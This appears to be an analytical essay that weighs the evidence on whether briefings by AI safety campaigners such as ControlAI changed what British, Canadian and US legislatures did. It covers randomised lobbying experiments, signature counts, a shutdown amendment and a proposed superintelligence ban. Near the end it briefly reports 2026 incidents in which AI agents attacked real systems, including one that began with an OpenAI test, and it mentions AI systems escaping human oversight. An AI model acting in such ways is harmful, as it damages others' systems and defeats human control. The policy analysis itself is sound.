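A third experiment brought the parties together. Members of a bipartisan caucus for first-term legislators each proposed several bills, and each was randomly assigned one of their own to present at a meeting. Only nine of the 16 members turned up, which left nine bills chosen for discussion and 16 for comparison. Discussion had no overall effect on cosponsorship within the sponsor's own party. In the other party, it raised the cosponsorship rate by 4.4 percentage points from 3.9%, but the margin of error was nearly 5 points.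 Zelizer also estimates a 35-point rise in the other party's votes for the bills, but this is based on only eight bills, and the unadjusted difference was 10 points. There was no sign that discussion helped bills become law.

Such support can easily disappear, as it did for another bill presented to the caucus outside the experiment. A Democrat proposed booster seats for children up to age 12, and a majority of Republicans in the lower house voted for the bill. Then Tea Party activists and conservative radio hosts attacked it as overregulation. Legislators recalled the bill from the governor's desk and killed it, and a Republican who had cosponsored it after the caucus meeting withdrew his name. Supporters of AI safety laws will probably face similar attacks, since at least one well-funded campaign already opposes strict rules.

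### Does it matter who gives the briefing?

Zelizer briefed legislators as a member of caucus staff, whereas ControlAI is an outside group that wants something from them. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether this difference matters. In the second year of the veterans study, some legislators received information from the caucus staffer and others received the same information from an outside advocate. The advocate, a disabled veteran, was already known in the legislature because he had interned there and interviewed its members on a public access television show.

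Legislators assigned to the advocate were 1.2 points less likely to support a bill than those assigned to nobody, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Those assigned to the staffer were 4 points more likely to support it, with a margin of about 6. Camp and colleagues conclude that the information was influential when it came from the staffer but not from the advocate. The estimates are too uncertain to establish this, because the staffer's effect that year could have been zero and the ranges for the two messengers overlap. The first-year experiment is better evidence that a staffer can have an effect. The experiment also used only one staffer and one advocate that year, so any real difference between them could be due to their personalities.

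The other three experiments took place in a north-eastern state with a full-time legislature. Lobbyists for colleges sent legislators information about student aid or building grants and asked them to tweet their support. No more than 4% of any group did so, and in the last experiment nobody did. The information sheets clearly didn't produce widespread support, but with so few tweets the experiments could easily have missed a small effect.

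These results are discouraging for campaigners, but the lobbyists were working on bills and budget items that were already written. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may have more influence earlier, when legislators are setting the agenda or drafting a bill, which is when most AI safety briefings happen. The paper also discusses an experiment by Grose and colleagues in which lobbyists changed legislators' public positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by meeting them in the capitol.

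### Putting congressional offices in touch with researchers

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, run from Pennsylvania State University, tries to help congressional offices without lobbying them. Its staff first ask an aide what the office is working on and what evidence would help. They then find researchers in that field, train them to deal with Congress and arrange a meeting, hoping the office will stay in touch. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that a pilot with ten offices produced 79 requests for evidence, so demand was high among the offices that took part.

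Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), tested the model on child and family policy. They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to this service or to a control group that received publicly available research materials. About six months later, staff in the first group rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues than staff in the control group did. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they valued research for making specific decisions or for defending a position.

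That is weak evidence that attitudes changed. Only one of the three results passed the usual statistical test, and only narrowly. The staff were also telling the people who had just helped them how useful that kind of help was.

The effect on bills is more convincing because the researchers measured it from public records. In the first six months, the 96 offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained language about research. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the offices with the service introduced at least one such bill. The two groups had not differed in this way in the six months before the trial. About 60 offices introduced such a bill. Assuming the groups were equal in size, the difference was about six offices if the 23% is a relative increase, or 11 if it means percentage points.

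The coders counted calls for new research as well as references to studies and statistics, so a bill could score well without research having improved it. For example, the AI bill from the hosts of the Senate's Insight Forums mostly asked for reports, and it might have scored well. The service did not lead offices to introduce more bills on children and families, and it wasn't meant to.

Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, by two of the trial's leaders, also reports that federal behavioural health bills citing scientific evidence were over three times as likely to become law as those that didn't. But the citations weren't randomly assigned, and sponsors with more staff or better prospects may also be more likely to cite research. Adding a few references to a bill that would otherwise fail probably won't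 get it passed.

The trial also randomly assigned 226 researchers to the service or to standard training materials. Among those who got only the materials, contact with policymakers and knowledge of lobbying rules both fell. Researchers in the service learned more about the rules and kept up their contact. This could matter for AI safety groups that want scientists to brief lawmakers, because they need those scientists to still be willing a year later.

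### Fact sheets by email

Arranging meetings takes a lot of staff time, so the Penn State team also tested email, which takes less. During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, they sent up to 75 emails each to 3,034 state legislators on health committees and none to another 1,016 (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*). The emails carried researchers' names and linked to short fact sheets. Legislators who were sent the emails published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language than those who were not.

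The team identified these posts by searching for words and phrases. Posts with technical terms rose by 67%, while posts about producing or sharing new knowledge fell by 31%. The emails changed some offices' vocabulary, but a press aide can borrow a phrase from a fact sheet without the legislator learning anything. Each mailing also led to an average of two meaningful exchanges, such as a request for a meeting, or about one for every 1,500 legislators emailed. A small organisation with one good fact sheet might be very happy with that many.

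Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* (2022) summarises four trials of emails to legislators on subjects such as domestic violence and police violence. Putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by committee most often helped get the emails opened. Choosing legislators who had mentioned the subject in public helped less consistently. A campaigner with a new fact sheet on AI might therefore do better to start with members of the relevant committee than with legislators who have spoken about AI.

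Stories may also help. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five trials, each of 5,946 to 11,212 emails about substance use. The recipients were "legislative champions" who had already shown an interest in the subject, so the results may not apply to an office that has never considered it.

Getting more lawmakers to open an email doesn't always get more of them to act on it. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails—but only Democrats* (2022) describes a trial that sent state legislators evidence about harmful childhood experiences. Legislators opened the first email 43% more often when local economic costs were added to the state data. The increase was only among Democrats. The added data had no effect on how many legislators clicked through to the policy brief or asked to talk to the researchers.

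### How much of this applies to AI safety?

Of these four bodies of work, only Schiff and Schiff's experiment is about AI. It took place about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when emails about AI were more of a novelty to state legislators. It measured clicks and attendance, which are on the lowest rung of the ladder of outcomes. Its ethical frame covered harms such as wrongful arrest, but not catastrophe. Campaigners can cite it to show that legislators will read about AI's social harms as readily as about competition with China, but not that they will respond well to warnings of extinction.

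AI researchers are starting to run other experiments on legislatures. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2025 conjoint experiment in South Korea's National Assembly. In this kind of experiment, people choose between invented policy packages. Their choices can show which rules they prefer, but the method doesn't test whether a briefing or an email changes anyone's mind.

The findings about email are the most likely to apply to AI safety. A name in a subject line probably works much the same whether the fact sheet is about domestic violence or AI, and a campaign can test it again at almost no cost. Zelizer's results are harder to transfer. Helping veterans is popular with both parties, and no registered lobbyist represented veterans in that legislature, so the briefings had little competition, whereas AI companies brief lawmakers all the time. Cosponsoring a veterans' bill also carries much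 less political risk than publicly worrying about human extinction. The effect of a single AI safety briefing on an average lawmaker could therefore be well below five points. But many lawmakers still know very little about AI, which gives a briefing more room to make a difference.

Campaigners could replace some of this guesswork with tests of their own. A group that plans to approach every MP could brief a randomly chosen half first, then compare the two halves before briefing the rest. It could also randomise the subject lines of its invitations, using "extinction" in half and "AI safety" in the other half. Within a few weeks it would have some idea of whether "extinction" leads to fewer meetings.

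## Did the briefings change what parliaments do?

The evidence on ControlAI's campaign starts with what happened after its briefings, because it did not choose at random which lawmakers to brief. By 5 May 2026, 125 British lawmakers had signed its statement. lgonza also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a government bill. Since then a Labour MP has introduced ControlAI's own bill to ban superintelligence, and ControlAI says its briefings led to parliamentary hearings in Canada. None of this has yet changed the law.

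### What a signature is worth

A lawmaker's signature on a call for AI regulation has political value but no legal force. The lawmaker can still vote against every AI bill, and the government doesn't have to respond. Friedman (2025), in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, names a former minister for AI and a former defence secretary among the supporters of one such call.

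Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 of the 650 MPs (7%) had signed. The other 32 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and have no vote at Westminster.

The list grew fastest in 2025. ControlAI had about 25 signatures in mid-May and passed 100 in the second week of December, gaining roughly 11 a month. It gained about 25 more over the next five months, or five a month. Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the ban, still put the total at "over 125" in an article written after the change of government later in 2026.

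Signing slowed, so support doesn't seem to have kept growing faster as each supporter brought in others. ControlAI may already have reached most of the lawmakers who were easy to persuade, or its small team may have spent the spring on the amendment. The slowdown is weak evidence that interest fell, because by then some supporters were doing more than signing.

### Debates in the Lords

One of the two Lords debates was probably the 8 January 2026 debate on AI risks in Grand Committee, where peers speak and a minister replies but there is no vote. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records one peer urging the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development on British soil and champion an international ban. Connor Leahy of ControlAI asked Canadian MPs to prevent its development on Canadian soil, so the peer's wording probably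 came from ControlAI's campaign.

The peer was already concerned about the subject before hearing from ControlAI. They described a lifelong interest that began with a book, and had first spoken about it in the Lords as a hereditary peer in their twenties. ControlAI may have usefully given them clearer demands and a reason to speak that day, but it didn't have to change their mind.

The government's answers hardly changed that winter. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" but that AI was already regulated. In December, when ControlAI passed 100 signatures, the science department also told Friedman that AI was already regulated. In January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath raised superintelligence at question time. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government replied that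 people still disagree about its definition and whether it is achievable, and that the AI Security Institute helps to assess emerging risks.

Peers also had other reasons to ask about AI safety. On 3 February Lord Tarassenko suggested that the government set up a commission or working group of experts. He cited the second International AI Safety Report, published that day with guidance from 100 experts in 30 countries, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026). A tally of Lords questions on AI safety would include this exchange whether or not ControlAI influenced it.

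When peers asked about AI legislation in July, the minister pointed to a planned "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief. The minister presented the bill as a way to seize AI's opportunities, whereas ControlAI's statement calls for binding rules for the most powerful systems.

### The emergency shutdown clause

The amendment, New Clause 12 (NC12), had a better chance of becoming law than a separate bill, because it would have become part of a government cyber security bill that was likely to pass. Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input, and a cross-party group of MPs tabled it on 18 March 2026. Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it.

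Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text of NC12. Ministers could make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale harm to human life. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey such an order and hold regular exercises. The government would have to explain any order to Parliament within seven days.

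NC12 would only have allowed regulations to create the shutdown power, since its wording was that they "may" do so. Its firmest requirement was a report every six months on what could cause an AI emergency, including systems that can escape human oversight. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents the clause as possibly the first definition of superintelligence in law. That overstates the clause, which mentions superintelligent AI only as one kind of system for the reports to consider.

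MPs debated NC12 on 16 June along with many other proposed changes. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists three amendments that went to a vote that day, all of which the government's majority defeated. NC12 was not one of them. The bill then passed its final Commons stage without a vote. Because MPs never voted on NC12, there is no record of how many of ControlAI's signatories would have voted for it.

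The idea returned in September, when peers called for an AI "kill switch" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government rejected an emergency switch, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, summarising a BBC report). This objection is strong if the dangerous system is running abroad, but much weaker if it is in a British data centre and is damaging British networks, which is the main case that NC12 covered.

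In October the government tabled its own AI amendment to the same bill, which had been in the Lords since June. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents occur and prevent repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

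If Parliament passes that amendment, it will matter more than anything else that followed the campaign. But it resembles NC12 less than another proposal debated in June, which would have sent technical data on AI incidents to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours. ControlAI's supporters may have helped to bring AI into the debate over a cyber security bill, but the government also had its own obvious reasons to want information about AI-related attacks.

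### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. Introducing a bill this way doesn't commit the Commons to support it. The bill still needs a second reading, detailed scrutiny and further votes in both Houses, and the government controls most of the Commons' debating time.

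ControlAI's draft would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. Pinsent Masons reports that it would also restrict the technologies that lead up to it, create criminal offences with large fines or prison sentences, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. The draft defines the banned systems by their ability to defeat or get around the human authorities responsible for them. A regulator would have to judge whether a system had that ability before the system used it, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

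The government said the bill was not the "right approach" and said it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills without government backing usually have little chance of passing, and MPs often propose them to raise awareness (MLex, 2026, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*).

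Parliament set the second reading of Sobel's bill for 13 November, but no published account appears to describe a debate that day. Five days later, Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that the Plaid Cymru MP would lead a debate. The word "first" suggests that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill, though the Commons had already debated AI safety in December 2025.

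The bill did produce better evidence of what ControlAI's supporters believe. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue an international agreement (Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The campaign statement asks only for regulation, so it could not show how many signatories wanted a ban. The letter has about three-quarters as many names as the statement had from Westminster in May. The two lists may contain different people, but support for a ban clearly extended beyond a few enthusiasts.

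### Who persuaded the prime minister?

On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that nations must agree that humans should always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This was a clear change in emphasis from the previous winter's answers, though he did not endorse Sobel's bill.

Several people could claim some credit. Burnham read out part of a letter about companies using AI to build their next models, which the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. Byrne (2026) writes in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the prime minister had picked up many of the principles in an AI safety report that Byrne and his colleagues had published a fortnight earlier. ControlAI's supporters had asked for action through the G20 in September. Events outside Parliament had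 also raised the pressure on Burnham.

The timing suggests that the briefings had little immediate effect on the government. Most of the signatures came before 2026, but the government's public position barely changed until September. The briefings could still have had a delayed effect, for example by creating a group of informed lawmakers who were ready to act when AI became more urgent. If so, the campaign's main value was in preparing lawmakers, and its effect is very hard to separate from that of the events that made the preparation useful.

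### Hearings in Canada

Miotti writes that ControlAI's work led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. Miotti names seven witnesses: three from ControlAI, two from the Future of Life Institute, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the AI researcher David Krueger. Parliamentary committees can question witnesses and publish recommendations, but they can't change the law on their own.

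The briefings may have changed who spoke at the hearings more than whether the hearings took place. One small organisation is very unlikely to have provided three witnesses without its briefings. But a committee that had already decided to study AI would have needed witnesses anyway, and ControlAI's employee in Canada had recently introduced himself to about 100 lawmakers. It would help to know which members proposed the hearings and whether ControlAI had met them first, but neither Miotti nor lgonza says.

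### How ControlAI compares with other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author tried to judge the British results by comparing ControlAI with eight other campaigns. Both belong to Torchbearer Community and declare its ties to ControlAI. They published their figures and invited criticism, so readers can redo the comparison.

The campaigns had very different aims. Zero Hour asked MPs and peers to support a climate and nature bill, and the People's Pledge campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask collected MPs' signatures on an early day motion (a type of parliamentary statement) in favour of a climate law. The Conservative Environment Network and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group organised Conservative MPs on opposite sides of environmental policy. Results UK runs cross-party groups of parliamentarians.

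The last two campaigns did not recruit national lawmakers, so they are of little use for estimating how quickly anyone can recruit MPs. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign got 1,152 local councillors to sign a pledge in two months, and Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters. The table gives the average monthly rate for the other campaigns, calculated from the evaluators' figures.

| Campaign | Supporters counted | Period | All per month | MPs per month |
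|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| ControlAI | 125 lawmakers, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 MPs | 3 years | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Results UK | at least 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 0.8 | not given |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 | 0.7 |

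ControlAI ranks second if all lawmakers are counted, which fits the evaluators' conclusion that it is "at or near the top" for speed. If only MPs are counted, it is level with Zero Hour and well behind the People's Pledge. Both counts are reasonable. Peers can hold debates and amend bills, and ControlAI relied on them for both of its Lords debates. But MPs decide whether a government survives, and they risk more by signing because voters can remove them.

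The monthly rate also depends on the start date. The evaluators count 16 months from December 2024, while García Martínez counts briefings from September 2024. Counting from September gives 20 months and lowers ControlAI's rate to 6.3 lawmakers or 2.3 MPs a month. Averages also make young campaigns look better, because an older campaign has usually recruited its easiest supporters long ago. Comparing each campaign's first 16 months would be fairer.

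The evaluators reply that ControlAI had a much harder job, because climate change and EU membership were familiar subjects with organised supporters, whereas few lawmakers had heard of superintelligence. When ControlAI started, they write, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. The People's Pledge also had a sympathetic press, and Boris Johnson signed it within ten days.

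This is a good reply, but novelty can also make recruiting easier. MPs who signed the People's Pledge took a side in a bitter argument in British politics, whereas the parties had no opposing positions on superintelligence. The evaluators rate ControlAI's request as highly demanding, which seems too high because the statement asks the government to keep its own promise.

They also stress ControlAI's small staff and say it used fewer resources than any comparable campaign. Their own figures don't clearly support this. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament for 16 months, or 48 staff-months, and gained roughly one MP per staff-month. Zero Hour had one or two people on parliamentary work and gained between 1.5 and 2.9 MPs per staff-month, while the People's Pledge gained between 1.5 and 2.4. With peers and devolved members included, ControlAI's rate is 2.6 and Zero Hour's is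 between 1.9 and 3.7. Zero Hour did have more than 75,000 registered supporters to press their own MPs, but ControlAI's mailing list had about 50,000 British subscribers by 2026.

Fast recruitment is also a poor guide to results. The government announced a climate change bill 18 months after the Big Ask began, and Parliament passed it two years later. At about the same age, ControlAI had an amendment that never reached a vote. ControlAI could hardly have matched the Big Ask, which had up to 150 staff, a coalition of more than 100 organisations and a subject that politicians already accepted. Still, the evaluators concluded that more money for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective ways to prevent extinction. That conclusion depends on ControlAI achieving results like the climate law, but their comparison measures only recruitment.

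A campaign can also lose supporters quickly. The Conservative Environment Network's membership fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI is less exposed to one party's defeat because its supporters come from several parties, but it will still have to replace any who lose their seats.

### What the 48.5% conversion rate measures

The evaluators calculated the share of briefed lawmakers who signed. They sensibly left out anyone who signed without a meeting or before one began, since the briefing didn't produce those signatures.

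The 48.5% rate is useful to a campaigner who has already booked a meeting. A campaign that approaches a whole parliament will probably get a much lower rate. ControlAI contacted all British lawmakers and got signatures from 7% of MPs. The evaluators give no conversion rate for the other eight campaigns, so it is unclear whether 48.5% is unusually high. The rate also doesn't show how many of the briefed lawmakers would have signed after reading only a one-page letter.

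### Access to ministers

The evaluators also compared ControlAI's access to government with the AI industry's. In official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, they found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI involving companies and other supporters of the technology, and about one involving ControlAI. The science department held 314 of the industry meetings, or about five a week. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 for everyone outside the industry.

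The evaluators concede that the comparison is not like for like. ControlAI concentrated on backbench MPs and peers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose, so the records omit most of its work and any industry lobbying of the same people. More than 50 organisations held the 530 meetings between them, whereas ControlAI, which held one, has about three people working on Parliament. Ministers also have ordinary reasons to meet companies, such as investment or public contracts.

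The comparison between companies and everyone outside the industry is more informative, because it doesn't depend on ControlAI's choice of targets. It suggests that ministers hear much more from AI companies than from people worried about AI. This imbalance makes the government's caution about new rules less surprising, but it doesn't show that the meetings caused that caution.

### What would a fair test need?

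ControlAI could have tested the effect of its briefings by offering them first to a random half of the 650 MPs. Researchers who didn't know which MPs had received the offer could then have judged whether each MP publicly raised loss of control or superintelligence within a year.

If 5% of the other 325 MPs would speak anyway, the test could reliably detect a rise of about

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 325 + 0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 325) ≈ 0.06

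or 6 percentage points. Here 1.96 is the usual standard for ruling out chance (5% significance), and 0.84 gives the test an 80% probability of detecting a real effect of that size, known as its power. The share who spoke would have to rise from 5% to 11%, or from about 16 MPs to 36.

That would be difficult, because most MPs would decline the offer. ControlAI briefed about 9% of the Commons in 17 months. At that rate, only about 29 of the 325 MPs offered a briefing would attend. The test needs 20 extra speakers, so about two-thirds of those who attended would have to speak publicly because of the briefing. Even excellent briefings could therefore give an inconclusive result.

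A waiting list would make better use of the same meetings. ControlAI could invite everyone, then randomly assign half of those who accept to meet now and the rest to meet six months later. With 140 lawmakers, the number it briefed up to February 2026, each group would have 70. If 5% of those waiting spoke within the six months, the test could detect a rise of about 15 percentage points. This is still a large effect, but far smaller than the first design would need among those who attended. The test would measure the effect of briefings only on lawmakers willing to meet ControlAI, but those are the only lawmakers it can brief.

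Campaigners who believe that superintelligence may arrive within a few years won't want to make 70 willing lawmakers wait for a briefing. But three advisers can't meet 140 people at once, so many would have to wait anyway, and ControlAI could choose the order at random.

### When lawmakers tell their colleagues

Both designs are vulnerable to spillover, the effect of a briefing on people who did not attend. ControlAI wants its supporters to win over colleagues, so if the campaign works as intended, some of its effect will reach the comparison group.

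Suppose briefings raised the share of invited MPs who spoke publicly by 8 percentage points, and conversations with those MPs raised the share among the others by 4. The test would show a difference of only 4 points, which is too small to detect reliably, even though the campaign had increased public statements among both groups. The more the effect spilled over to uninvited MPs, the more the test would underestimate it.

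Researchers could reduce the problem by assigning whole groups of MPs who talk to each other, such as those from the same party and region. This would make the results less precise, because MPs in a group tend to behave alike. With groups of ten and a modest correlation of 0.05 between members, the smallest detectable rise would grow from 6 points to about 7. Researchers could also brief nobody in some groups, a quarter of the members in others and three-quarters in the rest. Comparing the unbriefed members across the three kinds of group would show how much lawmakers learn from their colleagues.

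No study design within one parliament can stop MPs from reading a public list of signatures or hearing a speech in the chamber. Comparing whole countries would avoid this problem, and ControlAI plans to expand to the rest of the G7. But it already works in four of the seven countries, and randomising the order in which it enters the other three would provide very little evidence.

Even without an experiment, ControlAI could help by publishing the date of each lawmaker's first briefing, if the lawmakers agreed. Researchers could then check what each lawmaker had said about AI before the briefing and how soon afterwards they said more, using those briefed later as a rough comparison. The order wouldn't be random, since keen lawmakers probably accept sooner. But the dates would at least help separate lawmakers like the peer with the lifelong interest from those who first mentioned AI after ControlAI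 briefed them.

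## What else draws lawmakers' attention to AI?

A lawmaker who first mentions AI a month after a briefing may also have read about it in the news, heard from worried voters or taken a call from OpenAI. In September 2026, lawmakers in Washington faced all three within about a week. A group that claims credit for a speech or a bill therefore has to show that the lawmaker probably wouldn't have acted without the briefing.

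### Does the public lead Congress?

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested whether the American public leads Congress on AI or follows it. The data were 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned AI, all from January 2017 to December 2019. Schiff searched these texts by keyword for three issue frames: innovation, ethics, and competition with countries such as China.

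The main analysis asked whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did:

Congress's tweets = a + b × public tweets + error

The error is modelled with ARIMA, a standard tool for data in which each week's value depends partly on earlier weeks. The method usually compares changes between weeks, so a shared rise over three years isn't mistaken for influence. The table shows how many extra tweets Congress sent in a week when public tweets were one standard deviation higher. The margins of error are calculated from Schiff's p-values.

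| Subject of the tweets | Extra tweets from Congress | Increase over the average week |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 (±0.98) | 22% |
| Innovation | 0.46 (±0.37) | 20% |
| Ethics | 0.26 (±0.35) | 13% |
| Competition | 0.03 (±0.17) | 4% |

Schiff also used vector autoregression, which predicts each group's attention from what all three groups did in the previous two weeks and so helps to show whose attention changed first. The public's tweets explained about 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, while Congress had no such influence on the public.

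Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI in general but has no special role in drawing attention to ethics. But the estimates for ethics and innovation differ by 0.2 tweets a week, with a margin of error of about 0.5 on that difference, so the study does not show that Congress listens to the public less on ethics than on innovation.

The 22% figure is also shaky. It assumes Congress averaged 6.66 tweets about AI a week, but 1,477 tweets over three years would be about 9.5 a week, which would reduce the increase to 16%. People who tweet with #AI are not typical voters, since many probably work in technology or marketing. The models also leave out elections and focusing events, the sudden incidents that draw attention to a problem. Either could make the public and Congress tweet about AI in the same week without one influencing the other.

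Schiff also found that between 2017 and 2019, the share of AI tweets about ethics rose from almost zero to about half in Congress, but only from 5 or 6% to 8% among the public. Something other than public tweeting must have caused most of Congress's rise. It could have been press coverage, academics, colleagues or advocacy groups, so organised outreach may have worked, but the data don't show that it did.

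All this was before the release of ChatGPT, which may have caused the jump in local officials' support for regulation. By late 2026, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, according to a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Few people would oppose "guardrails" in general, but a lawmaker can see from that figure that voters care, without hearing it from a campaigner.

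### A resignation and a Senate bill

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action.

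Some journalists also credited Coxon with prompting a bill. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, wrote that Coxon's resignation had "motivated largely" a bipartisan AI safety bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) went further, saying that his post had brought the three senators together after a decade of hearings had failed to do so.

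The bill was probably well under way before Coxon resigned. LaCasse's source, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), appeared in the news outlet Semafor two days after Coxon's post. It called the bill "in-the-works" and reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft. Two days is very little time to negotiate, write and circulate a bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also reported aides as saying that the bill built on one Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. Coxon's warning gave the bill publicity and perhaps an earlier deadline.

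The momentum faded the day after Coxon's post, when Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns about the bill. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By 14 September, negotiators were discussing whether to make AI companies show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Cantwell opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak.

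On 15 September Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, told reporters he wasn't sure the bill would get "any traction". President Trump had just called the warnings about AI a hoax, and several senators said that Republicans hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. The next day, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". By the end of the month Cruz and Klobuchar had told them that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that any markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait until after the election. No published account appears to describe a markup since then, and by December members were talking about what the next Congress would do.

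No committee approved a bill in response to one of the most widely read warnings about AI ever published, even though the Senate's majority leader was already working on the subject. It would therefore be unreasonable to judge a 45-minute briefing a failure for not achieving that.

### The AI incidents of 2026

Coxon's post followed a summer of incidents in which AI systems acted against real computer systems. The best known, a July cyberattack on Hugging Face (a website where developers share AI models), began with an OpenAI test. Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and planned a subcommittee investigation. According to LaCasse, Hawley sent the company 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October.

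Lawmakers also used the incidents to argue for existing bills. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal had already introduced one that would create a federal programme to test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. In September they asked Senate leaders for a vote on it, writing that swarms of AI agents hacking public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and at least 17 other organisations also cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers as grounds for binding safety standards (ARI, 2026).

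It is harder to say how much attention the incidents drew by themselves. The rush of statements came in September, after Coxon's post, not in July. This might mean that lawmakers respond more to a resignation than to a technical report, but Congress is also away from Washington for most of August.

An event can also create demand for briefings. In the week after Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a closed briefing for members of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. If a senator who attended later backed a bill, the incident, the resignation and the briefing could all have contributed. It would make little sense to credit only one of them if the senator would not have attended the briefing without the other two.

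But a senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually lose credibility. That is one lawmaker's opinion, but campaigners who open with the risk of extinction are likely to meet others who share it.

### What companies ask for

AI companies lobby on a scale that safety groups can't match. Lobbying firms earned a record $37.2m from AI work in the last quarter of 2025, 38% more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026). That is about three-quarters of what ControlAI says it would need for a whole year. But publishers who want protection from AI and some AI companies that want stricter rules also hire lobbyists, so the total doesn't measure opposition to regulation.

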